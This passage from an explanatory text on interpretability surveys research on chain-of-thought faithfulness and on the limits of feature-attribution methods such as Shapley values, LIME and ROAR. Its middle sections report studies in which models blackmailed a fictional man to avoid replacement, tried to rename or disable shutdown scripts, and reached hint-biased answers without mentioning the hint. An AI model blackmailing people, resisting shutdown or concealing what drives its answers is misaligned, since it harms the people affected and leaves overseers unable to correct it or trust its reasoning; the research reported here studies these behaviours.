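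In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published an influential set of tests of this kind. In one, they interrupted the model partway through its reasoning and made it answer immediately. If this early answer matches the final one, the remaining steps probably weren't needed. In others, they altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

Tests that delete reasoning steps are easy to run but can mislead. If a late step states the answer, deleting it may only show that the model was copying that answer. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) varied whether the final answer was visible in prompts that contained worked reasoning, and found that performance depended much more on the visible answer than on the steps.

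Interrupting the model also understates the effect of early steps. Suppose the model proposes a good method in an early sentence and needs thirty more sentences to carry it out. If it has to answer right after the proposal, it will still get the answer wrong, so the proposal appears to have had no effect.

### Thought Anchors

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model finish. For each sentence S in a chain of reasoning, they ran the model 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote something else there or repeated the idea, and 100 times from just after S. They then compared the final answers:

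importance of S = D(answers without S ‖ answers with S)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 if S makes no difference. If the model is right 50% of the time without S and 90% of the time with it, and there is only one possible wrong answer, D is about 0.51.

The model often just rewords S, and those runs show little about what would happen without S. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only runs in which the replacement sentence differed enough from S in meaning, according to a second model.

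The study used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, so resampling 100 times from every sentence of one solution would take about 14,400 runs.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. The model initially worked towards 20, which counts four binary digits for every base-16 digit, and its chance of answering correctly fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it planned to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

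Bogdan and colleagues found the same difference across the solutions. When they forced the model to answer immediately, calculations seemed the most important. When they let it finish, sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. Once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the same calculations however it phrases the next line. A smaller Llama-based model showed a similar pattern.

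The method can also measure how one sentence affects another. In an incorrect solution to a problem about page numbers, the model wrote a sentence calculating a difference of 89. That sentence raised the chance of a later "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 24 percentage points. That doubt made the model 32 points more likely to go back over its steps, although it still ended with the wrong answer.

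These results come from 20 solutions per model, to problems that Bogdan and colleagues picked because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. On a problem that the model always solves, no sentence could change the distribution of answers, so even the sentences that the solution depends on would score zero. The estimates are also noisy when fewer than about ten of the 100 replacements differ in meaning. The paper's two attention-based methods agreed only weakly with resampling, with average correlations of about 0.2.

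### When the removed idea comes back

A model can restate a removed idea later in its reasoning. This is another form of masking, since the later sentence makes up for the missing one. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled repeatedly until the idea did not reappear. They counted the attempts this took and measured a sentence's importance only in runs where its content never came back.

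They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail a man named Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. Four reasoning models sometimes did so, and their reasoning included statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such statements seem to suggest that the models blackmailed Kyle to save themselves.

The statements about survival were easy to remove, usually within one to four attempts. Removing them barely affected how the models acted, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects. Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalisations rather than causes.

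The result is good evidence that the written statements weren't driving the decision, but weaker evidence about the motive, because a model may respond to something in the prompt without writing it down. Another experiment in the same paper shows how this can happen. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)." They chose 40 questions on which the hint had worked, and for each, a chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied the first few sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue.

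The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. No single sentence contained the bias, so a method that removes one sentence at a time could easily miss it. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

### Edits that the model would not have written

Older tests of reasoning often insert sentences that a person wrote. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with ones the model produced itself. They tried to discourage the model from blackmail or from leaking information to outsiders by adding a sentence to its reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. In one version, they wrote the sentence by hand or took it from another chain of reasoning. In the other, they sampled many continuations from the model at the point of insertion and picked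 one with the right meaning.

The handwritten and borrowed sentences had effects close to zero, while some kinds of sampled sentence eliminated the behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text right after them in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sampled ones. The handwritten sentences often didn't fit what came before, and the text the model generated next either didn't reflect them or quickly returned to the earlier plan.

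A foreign sentence inserted into a model's reasoning is the language-model version of an unrealistic input. If the output doesn't change, an investigator may conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter, when the model has only disregarded that sentence. Sampling replacement sentences from the model avoids this problem, but it can test only ideas that the model has some chance of producing at that point. It also requires a service that lets the investigator restart the model partway through its reasoning.

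Resampling doesn't always require thousands of runs per answer. To study how a small model evaluated job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of reasoning for each combination of résumé and name, and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. Sentences saying that a candidate was overqualified strongly lowered the chance of an interview, and sentences mentioning something unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often lowered it too. The averages show which considerations matter across many answers, but not which sentence decided a particular answer.

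### Changing the instructions to explain an agent

An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer. When an agent does something unexpected, an investigator can test different explanations by changing its instructions in different ways and checking whether the behaviour persists.

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a mechanism that was about to shut them down. One explanation was self-preservation. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated a similar setting in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The agent had to request mathematics problems one at a time and submit all its answers at the end. When it requested the third problem, a message warned that the next request would shut it down, so it couldn't make that request and still finish its task.

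They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times with each of several instructions and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem.

| Instructions | Complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |

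In many of the other 93% of runs, the model submitted its answers early or saved them, which Palisade would not have counted as resistance. But in some runs that included the warning, the model tried to rename or disable the shutdown script.

If the model valued survival for its own sake, the threat to wipe it should have made it less willing to comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also restored the original instructions and moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. The model complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. These tests are strong evidence that in this setting the models resisted because shutdown interfered with the task. They don't rule out a weak preference for survival, or rare resistance. Even with no resistance in 1,000 runs, the true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3%.

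The increase from 84% to 100% is harder to interpret because the third version of the instructions made two changes. It gave shutdown priority, and it told the model to keep requesting problems, because the model had sometimes stopped acting altogether as a way to accept a shutdown. Some of the improvement may have come from the second instruction.

A commenter on the study objected to calling the cause "ambiguity". The commenter argued that the model had correctly worked out that shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. The commenter added that more capable models might reason the same way about many goals, and nobody can write an instruction for each case. One of the researchers replied that the behaviour fits a narrower explanation, that the model is trying to finish its assigned task, and that the experiment adds little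 evidence for a general drive.

Both accounts predict the results in the table, so these changes to the prompt can't show which is right. The results are evidence against the more alarming reading of Palisade's original report, that models treat survival as a goal in itself.

The model may also have interpreted the situation as a possible test. In 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply with the original instructions, its reasoning discussed whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With the advance warning, there were far fewer failures, but 89% of them included such reasoning. An instruction that makes clear what to do about the shutdown could therefore change how the model interprets the test, as well as what it prioritizes.

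Other wordings have produced different results. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* lists increasingly firm prompts from Palisade, the last of which says that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". These prompts reduced resistance but didn't end it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also found Palisade's prompts less effective than their own when they tried them in their setting, although both sets give shutdown priority.

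The position of an instruction also matters. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message. Before attributing a change in behaviour to an instruction's meaning, an investigator should therefore try the instruction in several wordings and in both places.

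## What has been proved about the limits of attribution scores

Researchers have proved that a feature's attribution score can be a misleading guide to what would happen if the feature changed, even when the method calculates every score exactly. People tend to read the scores as such a guide.

Suppose a lender's model has one input, the number of years an applicant has spent in their job, and the baseline is 0 years. If a method's scores must add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline, as Shapley values do, that input's score must equal the whole change, f(x) − f(0).

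Let f(x) be a model's decision for an applicant with x years in the job, where 1 means approval, and let f(0) = 0, f(5) = 0 and f(6) = 1. An applicant with five years in the job gets an attribution score of 0 for that feature. One more year would turn the refusal into an approval, yet most people would conclude from the score that the model ignores time in the job.

Now let f(0) = 0, f(5) = 1 and f(6) = 0.5. The same applicant gets a score of +1, although one more year would halve the output. Both scores correctly compare five years with none, but they contain no information about f(6), which the applicant probably wants to know.

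### Scores as evidence in a test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) generalizes such examples into a theorem about every attribution method that has two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness, also called local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the model's prediction minus its average prediction over a baseline distribution. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

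The theorem treats the reader of an explanation as someone testing two hypotheses about the model near a particular case, for example that another year in the job raises the output or that it lowers it. A test is any rule for choosing one of the hypotheses based on the scores, possibly with some randomness. It has a success rate for each hypothesis, which is its lowest probability of choosing correctly across all the models for which that hypothesis is true.

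Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on complete and linear scores can guarantee that its success rate when the correct answer is "raises" and its success rate when it isn't add up to more than 100%. Guessing without the scores already reaches that total. Flipping a coin gives 50% in each case, and always answering "raises" gives 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

The proof uses two models that behave differently near the case but have the same scores. Suppose half of the baseline applicants have spent 0 years in their job and half have spent 10.

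| | f(0) | f(5) | f(6) | f(10) | Baseline average | Score at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Model Q | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Another year raises the output of P and lowers the output of Q, but the test gets a score of +0.2 for both. If it answers "raises" 70% of the time for that score, it is right 70% of the time about P and 30% about Q. These two rates add up to 100% however often it answers "raises".

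If a few baseline applicants had spent six years in their job, the two averages would differ, but a change to Q at 10 years could make them equal again. So the theorem requires a baseline that includes values away from the case, and a class of models flexible enough to behave one way near the case and in an unrelated way further away. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. With many features, the same construction works on each feature separately, because linearity keeps their scores from affecting one another.

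This is a worst-case result. P and Q are possible models, but the theorem doesn't show that training tends to produce such pairs. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, in which methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing. That seems to me more worrying than the theorem, because nobody had designed those models to produce misleading scores.

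### Asking the model directly

They propose instead to decide what one wants to know and then query the model about it. To find out whether a sixth year helps this applicant, the investigator changes 5 to 6 and runs the model once. P gives 0.9 and Q gives 0.1.

It takes more queries to check whether an extra year ever lowers the output for applicants of a certain kind. The investigator can pick such applicants at random and query the model about each one twice, with and without the extra year. If the output falls for at least 5% of such applicants, a sample of 59 has at least a 95% chance of including one whose output falls, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. That takes 118 queries, however many features the model has.

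No finite sample can rule out exceptions too rare to appear in it. The investigator also has to know what to ask, and there are many possible questions about a model with thirty features. Attribution scores may still be useful for choosing which questions to ask first, as long as the investigator answers them by querying the model.

### When a score is informative

The theorem doesn't apply to simple classes of model. In a linear model, for example, a feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline average. A reader who knows the model is linear can divide the score by that difference to get the weight, which describes how the model responds to the feature at every input.

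Attribution scores that satisfy completeness can also answer questions about the total change from the baseline, because they add up to that change by definition. If a model has a single yes-or-no input and the baseline is 0, this is the only change to ask about, since the only alternative to 1 is 0. Problems arise with inputs like age or savings, which can change in many ways.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result to other kinds of explanation. Someone who sees a prediction can rule out every model that would have given a different one. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it also rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the prediction alone left possible.

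By this standard, Shapley values with a marginal fill are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. A deep enough tree can put each of any finite number of other applicants in its own tiny leaf, give each one any output, and still produce the same Shapley values for the original applicant. This remains true if the model is a sum of one such tree per feature, a form that most people consider easy to explain. A tree of depth at most K has no more than 2^K leaves, so it can't give each of an unlimited number of applicants its own leaf, and its Shapley values are informative.

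Anchors with a precision below 100% are also uninformative about trees of unlimited depth, and so are counterfactuals that only give some input with a different decision. A counterfactual that is certain to be the nearest one is informative, because everyone closer to the original applicant must get the same decision as that applicant. But the search methods people use aren't guaranteed to find the nearest one. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help either.

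The standard is strict because it counts only conclusions that are certain. An anchor with 95% precision is probably right about a random applicant who fits its rule, but it counts as uninformative because any particular applicant could be an exception. Günther and colleagues leave merely probable conclusions to future work. They also say that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or debugging, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

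For higher stakes, they propose adding information about how complex the model is. Suppose the bank approves scores of at least 0.6, the counterfactual is an otherwise identical applicant with eight years in the job and a score of 0.7, and the bank guarantees that one year never changes the score by more than 0.05. Then every otherwise identical applicant with six to ten years in the job will be approved. Without the guarantee, we can't tell from the counterfactual whether someone with seven years would be approved. An outside investigator can't establish such a guarantee by querying the model, because the score could jump between the points they tried.

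Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that if a task is complex enough and the model does it well, no explanation of any kind can be both short enough to understand and completely faithful to the model's behaviour.

### No method is best everywhere

Attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers an explanation. It shows that eight popular methods all fit a linear formula to the black box around one case, but they use different neighbourhoods and different measures of misfit.

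LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all run the model on inputs with features removed, but they weight these altered inputs differently. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input and averages the model's gradients (its rates of change). As the noise shrinks to zero, this average approaches the plain gradient.

The loan model shows the effect. For the applicant who scored 0.9, the earlier sections gave scores of 0.433 and 0.333 from LIME, 0.4 and 0.3 from KernelSHAP, and 0.5 and 0.4 from leave-one-out. Each pair belongs to an additive formula, and this is how far each formula is from the bank's actual score:

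| Features removed | LIME | KernelSHAP | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady income | 0.044 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Clean payment record | 0.044 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.089 | 0 | 0.2 |

Leave-one-out is exact if at most one feature is changed, but it is the least accurate of the three methods if both are. KernelSHAP is exact if neither or both features are changed and wrong if only one is.

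Han and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. Every formula of the chosen type has a worst-case error over all inputs, and the smallest of these errors sets a limit. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its error is at least that large. For additive formulas and these four inputs, the limit is 0.05, because the best an additive formula can do is spread the joint 0.2 evenly, which puts an error of 0.05 on each input. The proof only has to find the input where the explanation's error is largest and draw a neighbourhood around it. If the black box is itself a formula of the chosen type, the limit is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere.

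They also tested this on a neural network that predicted a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 predictions, they altered the features that each method rated least important and measured how much the output changed, with a smaller change counting as better. Which methods do best on such a test depends largely on how the features are altered. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion and integrated gradients did best when they set the features to zero, while SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best when they added random noise.

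Han and colleagues suggest a check for choosing among methods: if the black box is linear, the explanation should recover it. For numerical inputs, gradients pass because they return the weights, while methods that remove features fail because they return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. I doubt that this check does much to settle which method to use. Suppose a linear model adds 0.01 for every thousand pounds of savings, and an applicant has £20,000. Occlusion with a zero fill gives 0.2, which is what the savings contributed, and a gradient gives 0.01, which is what another thousand pounds would add. The applicant might reasonably ask for either figure.

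### Equally good models, different explanations

Many analysts explain a model to learn about the data behind it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* warns that several popular methods, including Shapley values, LIME and permutation importance, give non-zero scores to features that have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose one column records people's weight with their clothes on, and another records the weight of the clothes. A good model of body weight subtracts the second from the first, so the clothing column gets a non-zero score even if clothing weight is unrelated to body weight. The score is right about the model, which needs that column, but it would mislead anyone looking for features related to body weight.

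The other obstacle is that an equally accurate model might have used different features. *Signal or noise?* compared neural networks that classified heart recordings and differed only in the random seed used in training. All were accurate, but the attribution maps from different seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if correlated features can swap places between equally good models. A ranking is faithful if it orders features by their scores in the model, stable if it stays the same whichever of the equally good models is trained, and complete if, for any two features, it ranks one above the other. This sense of "complete" has nothing to do with scores adding up.

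The loan model is enough to prove this. The bank could have trained the formula that uses steady income (A) or the equivalent one that uses home ownership (C). A complete ranking has to put one of these two inputs first, say income. If the ranking is stable, income also comes first for the formula that uses only home ownership, so the ranking is unfaithful to that formula. Putting home ownership first causes the same problem for the formula that uses income.

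Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The core theorem assumes only that such a pair of models exists. The conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often the assumption holds.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also argue that if a training procedure treats two correlated features alike, each will rank above the other half the time, by chance. With boosted trees, the feature that the first tree happens to use explains most of what the two have in common, which leaves less for the other to add. A lasso regression may keep one and drop the other entirely. Random forests are much less affected, because their trees train independently and the differences average out.

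The size of the effect is less certain. The simplest version of their theory predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, boosted trees use the favoured one 5.3 times as often as the other. In their simulations, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

Their remedy is to give up completeness. The analyst trains perhaps 25 models with different random seeds, calculates each feature's average absolute Shapley value in each one, and averages the results. The bank can keep using its original model for decisions. In simulations with correlations from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging reduced the rate at which correlated features swapped places from 16–19% to less than 4%. Some pairs need many more models. In breast tumour data, two measures of tumour size still swapped places 29.8% of the time after averaging over 25 models, and stopped only at 50.

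Interchangeable features should tie, but with a limited number of models their averages will rarely be exactly equal. The analyst therefore also has to test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, and Caraker and colleagues provide such a test.

Averaging can also produce a ranking that is true of no model at all. These are the average absolute Shapley values over all loan applicants, with a marginal fill:

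| Feature | Formula with A | Formula with C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| No missed payments | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Owns a home | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The payment record ranks second in both formulas but first in the average. The average fairly summarizes what the bank's training procedure tends to produce, but it would mislead a refused applicant who wants to know what counted in the formula the bank actually used.

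*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) proposes the more cautious remedy of reporting only what holds for every sufficiently accurate model. This leaves some pairs of features unranked. With the two loan formulas, it leaves every pair unranked, because each formula reverses the other's ranking. An analyst could still report that a clean payment record raises every applicant's score under either formula.

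Both remedies require training more models, so an investigator who can only query someone else's model cannot use them. That investigator may not need them. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose notices to refused applicants would cite either income or debt-to-income ratio, depending on the random seed. Each notice could be accurate about the model that made the decision, though Caraker and colleagues treat the variation as a defect in the notices. The arbitrary part is which model the lender ended up with, and a better explanation would not change that.

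## How explanations are tested, on models and on people

Most explanations can't be checked against a right answer, because no one knows what the model actually relied on. Suppose a heatmap for a photograph of a bird highlights the sky. The classifier may rely on the sky, or it may rely on the bird and the heatmap may be wrong. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, warn that people can't reliably tell these cases apart. Molnar adds, in the textbook chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, that only simulated data can supply anything like a correct explanation.

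Researchers therefore test explanations against substitutes for the right answer. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that propose such tests, excluding tests on people, and sorted the tests into 41 groups. In the largest group, with 119 publications, researchers compare explanations with an answer they believe is right, such as the part of a photograph that people marked as the bird. In another 75, researchers alter the features that an explanation rates highly and record how the output changes. In a further 51, they measure the size of the explanation, since shorter ones are easier to read. Few of the tests have a threshold for a good result.

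### Deletion and insertion curves

If an explanation correctly identifies the important pixels, deleting them should quickly lower the model's output. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) bases two tests on this idea. In the deletion test, the investigator removes pixels starting with the most important, queries the model after each step and plots the output against the share of pixels removed. With a good ranking, the output falls fast and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better.

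The same test works on the loan applicant who scored 0.9. With a zero fill, the applicant's Shapley values rank steady income (A) first, the clean payment record (B) second and home ownership (C) last. Setting A to 0 lowers the score to 0.4. Setting B to 0 as well lowers it to 0.2, and setting C to 0 changes nothing. Each step removes a third of the features, so the area under the curve is

⅓ × [(0.9 + 0.4)/2 + (0.4 + 0.2)/2 + (0.2 + 0.2)/2] = 0.383

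With a conditional fill, the Shapley values rank the payment record first, with income and home ownership tied for second. The table shows the results of testing both rankings with each fill.

| Order of removal | Fill used in the test | Score after each step | Area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Zero | 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.383 |
| B, A, C | Zero | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.417 |
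| A, B, C | Conditional | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.767 |
| B, A, C | Conditional | 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.700 |

Each ranking scores best when the test uses the fill that produced it. The test can therefore show whether a ranking is good under a given fill, but not which fill to use.

Petsiuk and colleagues had to choose what to show in place of missing pixels. They started the insertion test from a blurred image, because a classifier may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. For deletion they used a plain colour, because a good classifier can often still recognise what was in a small region after it is blurred.

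A heatmap's shape also affects its result. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion favours maps that pick out important regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two tests alongside a method of their own, which does especially well on insertion. The method in *Making Sense of Dependence* does best on deletion.

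These tests at least measure something about the model. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted them to replace the practice of comparing heatmaps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct, but it would score lower when compared with a box around the car.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2026), in *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient*, remove the features an explanation rates lowest, then separately those it rates highest, and score the explanation by the gap in the model's performance between the two cases. Integrated gradients did best overall. Explanations with higher scores also agreed more closely with people's judgements about emotional words and important parts of images. This agreement is reassuring only if the models use the same evidence as people,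 which is often what an investigator is trying to find out.

### Removing and retraining

A deletion curve can fall because the altered images look like nothing in the training data, even if they still contain plenty of information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to rule this out with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

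1. Explain the model's prediction for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-rated pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other percentages. The lower the new models' accuracy, the better the explanation method.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such photographs reached 63.53%.

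They also tried ROAR on artificial data in which only four of 16 features carried any information, using the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 useless features, 75% of the total, were gone.

On three large image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. Two methods that add noise to the image many times and combine the resulting gradients did far better than random. One averages the squares of the gradients, and the other takes their variance.

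Like dropping a column and retraining, ROAR has the weakness that it measures new models instead of the one the investigator set out to explain. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to the original model. In the loan model, retraining without income doesn't reduce accuracy, because home ownership replaces it, but retraining without the payment record does. After one removal, ROAR therefore gives a better score to an explanation that ranks the payment record first, although the bank's formula depends more on income. Hooker and colleagues recognise the problem with redundant features and test the removal of several percentages of the features, so that a sudden drop in accuracy can show when the last redundant feature has been removed.

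Retraining can also introduce new clues. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels. For example, if an explanation covers exactly the bird in an image, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the model can learn to recognize.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring heatmaps improved ROAR results in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though they prove that such processing can't add information about the model.

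The shape of the removed region seems to be responsible. Song and colleagues deleted half of each bird photograph without using an explanation to choose the pixels. Retrained networks were still 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but 28% accurate when they formed a single random rectangle. Methods that mark solid regions therefore have an advantage. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from the shape of their maps.

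### Models with known rules

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by explaining a model whose rule they already know, as in the test of LIME on classifiers limited to ten words. Such tests catch clear mistakes, such as a high score for a word that the classifier never uses. They can't settle finer questions, because researchers can know the formula without knowing the right score. Even with the one-line loan formula, income's score for the same applicant can be 0.5, 0.4 or 0.225, depending on the method and the fill.

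If researchers build the rule into the data, they also have to check that the model has learned it. The model may instead rely on a feature correlated with the one in the rule, as the random forests did in the simulations by Strobl and colleagues. An explanation that correctly identifies that correlated feature would then fail the test.

Answers supplied by people are even less reliable. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a model may not reason like the people who marked the images, so an accurate explanation of a flawed model gets a low score. A map that always highlights the centre of the picture can score well.

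### Stability

An investigator can test stability without knowing the right answer by explaining the same case twice, or two nearly identical cases, and comparing the explanations. According to the textbook chapter, high stability is desirable unless the prediction changes sharply between the two cases.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) kept a model fixed and sorted the values of a continuous feature into bins, as a bank might replace exact ages with age groups. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of cases, but in one condition the SHAP scores changed greatly for 94% of cases while the class stayed the same. The sizes of the scores were less stable than their ranking. With LIME, rerunning the software changed the ranking more than the binning did. Some of the SHAP changes may be correct, because a model's probability can change a lot without changing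 the predicted class.

Stability is also easy to achieve in a useless way. A program that blamed every decision on income would pass any stability test.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and one-at-a-time ablation on 32 datasets. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a set of boosted trees on each dataset and sorted the results into ten groups by how well the models predicted. The table gives the range of the ten group averages for cases that all three models classified correctly.

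| Test | Better if | LIME | KernelSHAP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match between the scores and changes in the output | Higher | −0.08 to 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.57 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
| Deletion in order of importance | Lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Change in the explanation after a small change in the input | Lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.99 to 1.40 | 0.07 to 0.64 |

Ablation does best in the top row, but that result alone is not a good reason to choose it. The test alters features and checks whether the output changes as the scores predict, which is almost how ablation calculates its scores. Pereira and colleagues suggest that this is why ablation does well on it. The three methods get similar results on the deletion test.

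LIME matched the model's behaviour worst, yet its explanations were much more stable than KernelSHAP's. The settings probably explain part of this. LIME used a very narrow kernel. Both methods used only 200 samples for datasets that averaged 93 features, so some of KernelSHAP's instability may be sampling noise.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Among the cases that all the models got wrong, the largest change in an ablation explanation was 72.6. Pereira and colleagues conclude that explanation quality depended more on the dataset's complexity than on the model's accuracy.

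### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often find that two methods explain the same prediction differently, with no right answer to check them against. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They wanted the methods to pick the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs, but didn't mind if the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales.

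Krishna and colleagues turned these wishes into measures. Suppose two methods list the three most important features for a refused applicant:

| Place | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−) | Income (−) |
| 2 | Debts (−) | Age (−) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Debts (−) |

The lists contain the same features, so feature agreement is 100%. Only income is in the same place, so rank agreement is 33%. Income and debts have the same sign in both lists, so sign agreement is 67%. Signed rank agreement requires the same place and the same sign, which only income has, so it is 33%.

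They compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods agreed better on which features were in the top five, but any two lists of five out of seven features must share at least three.

The disagreement was worse for news articles. Most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores stabilized, so too few samples can't explain the disagreement.

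LIME and KernelSHAP mostly agreed on photographs divided into patches, with 95% feature agreement, 92% sign agreement and 85% rank agreement. But the rankings of single pixels by two of the gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, had a correlation of only 0.001.

Two explanation methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative only if both methods use the same fill and measure the same quantity. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing the fills.

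### Picking a favourite

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was offered. They chose gradient times input, which multiplies each feature's gradient by its value, 7.0% of the time it was offered.

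About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third, participants said the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing on that basis is risky, because an explanation is most useful when the model does something nobody expected.

Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Half of them relied on a personal favourite or rule of thumb, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. Krishna and colleagues also cite a study by Kaur and others, which found that data scientists don't understand the standard tools well and can't use them effectively to debug models.

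### Reducing the disagreement

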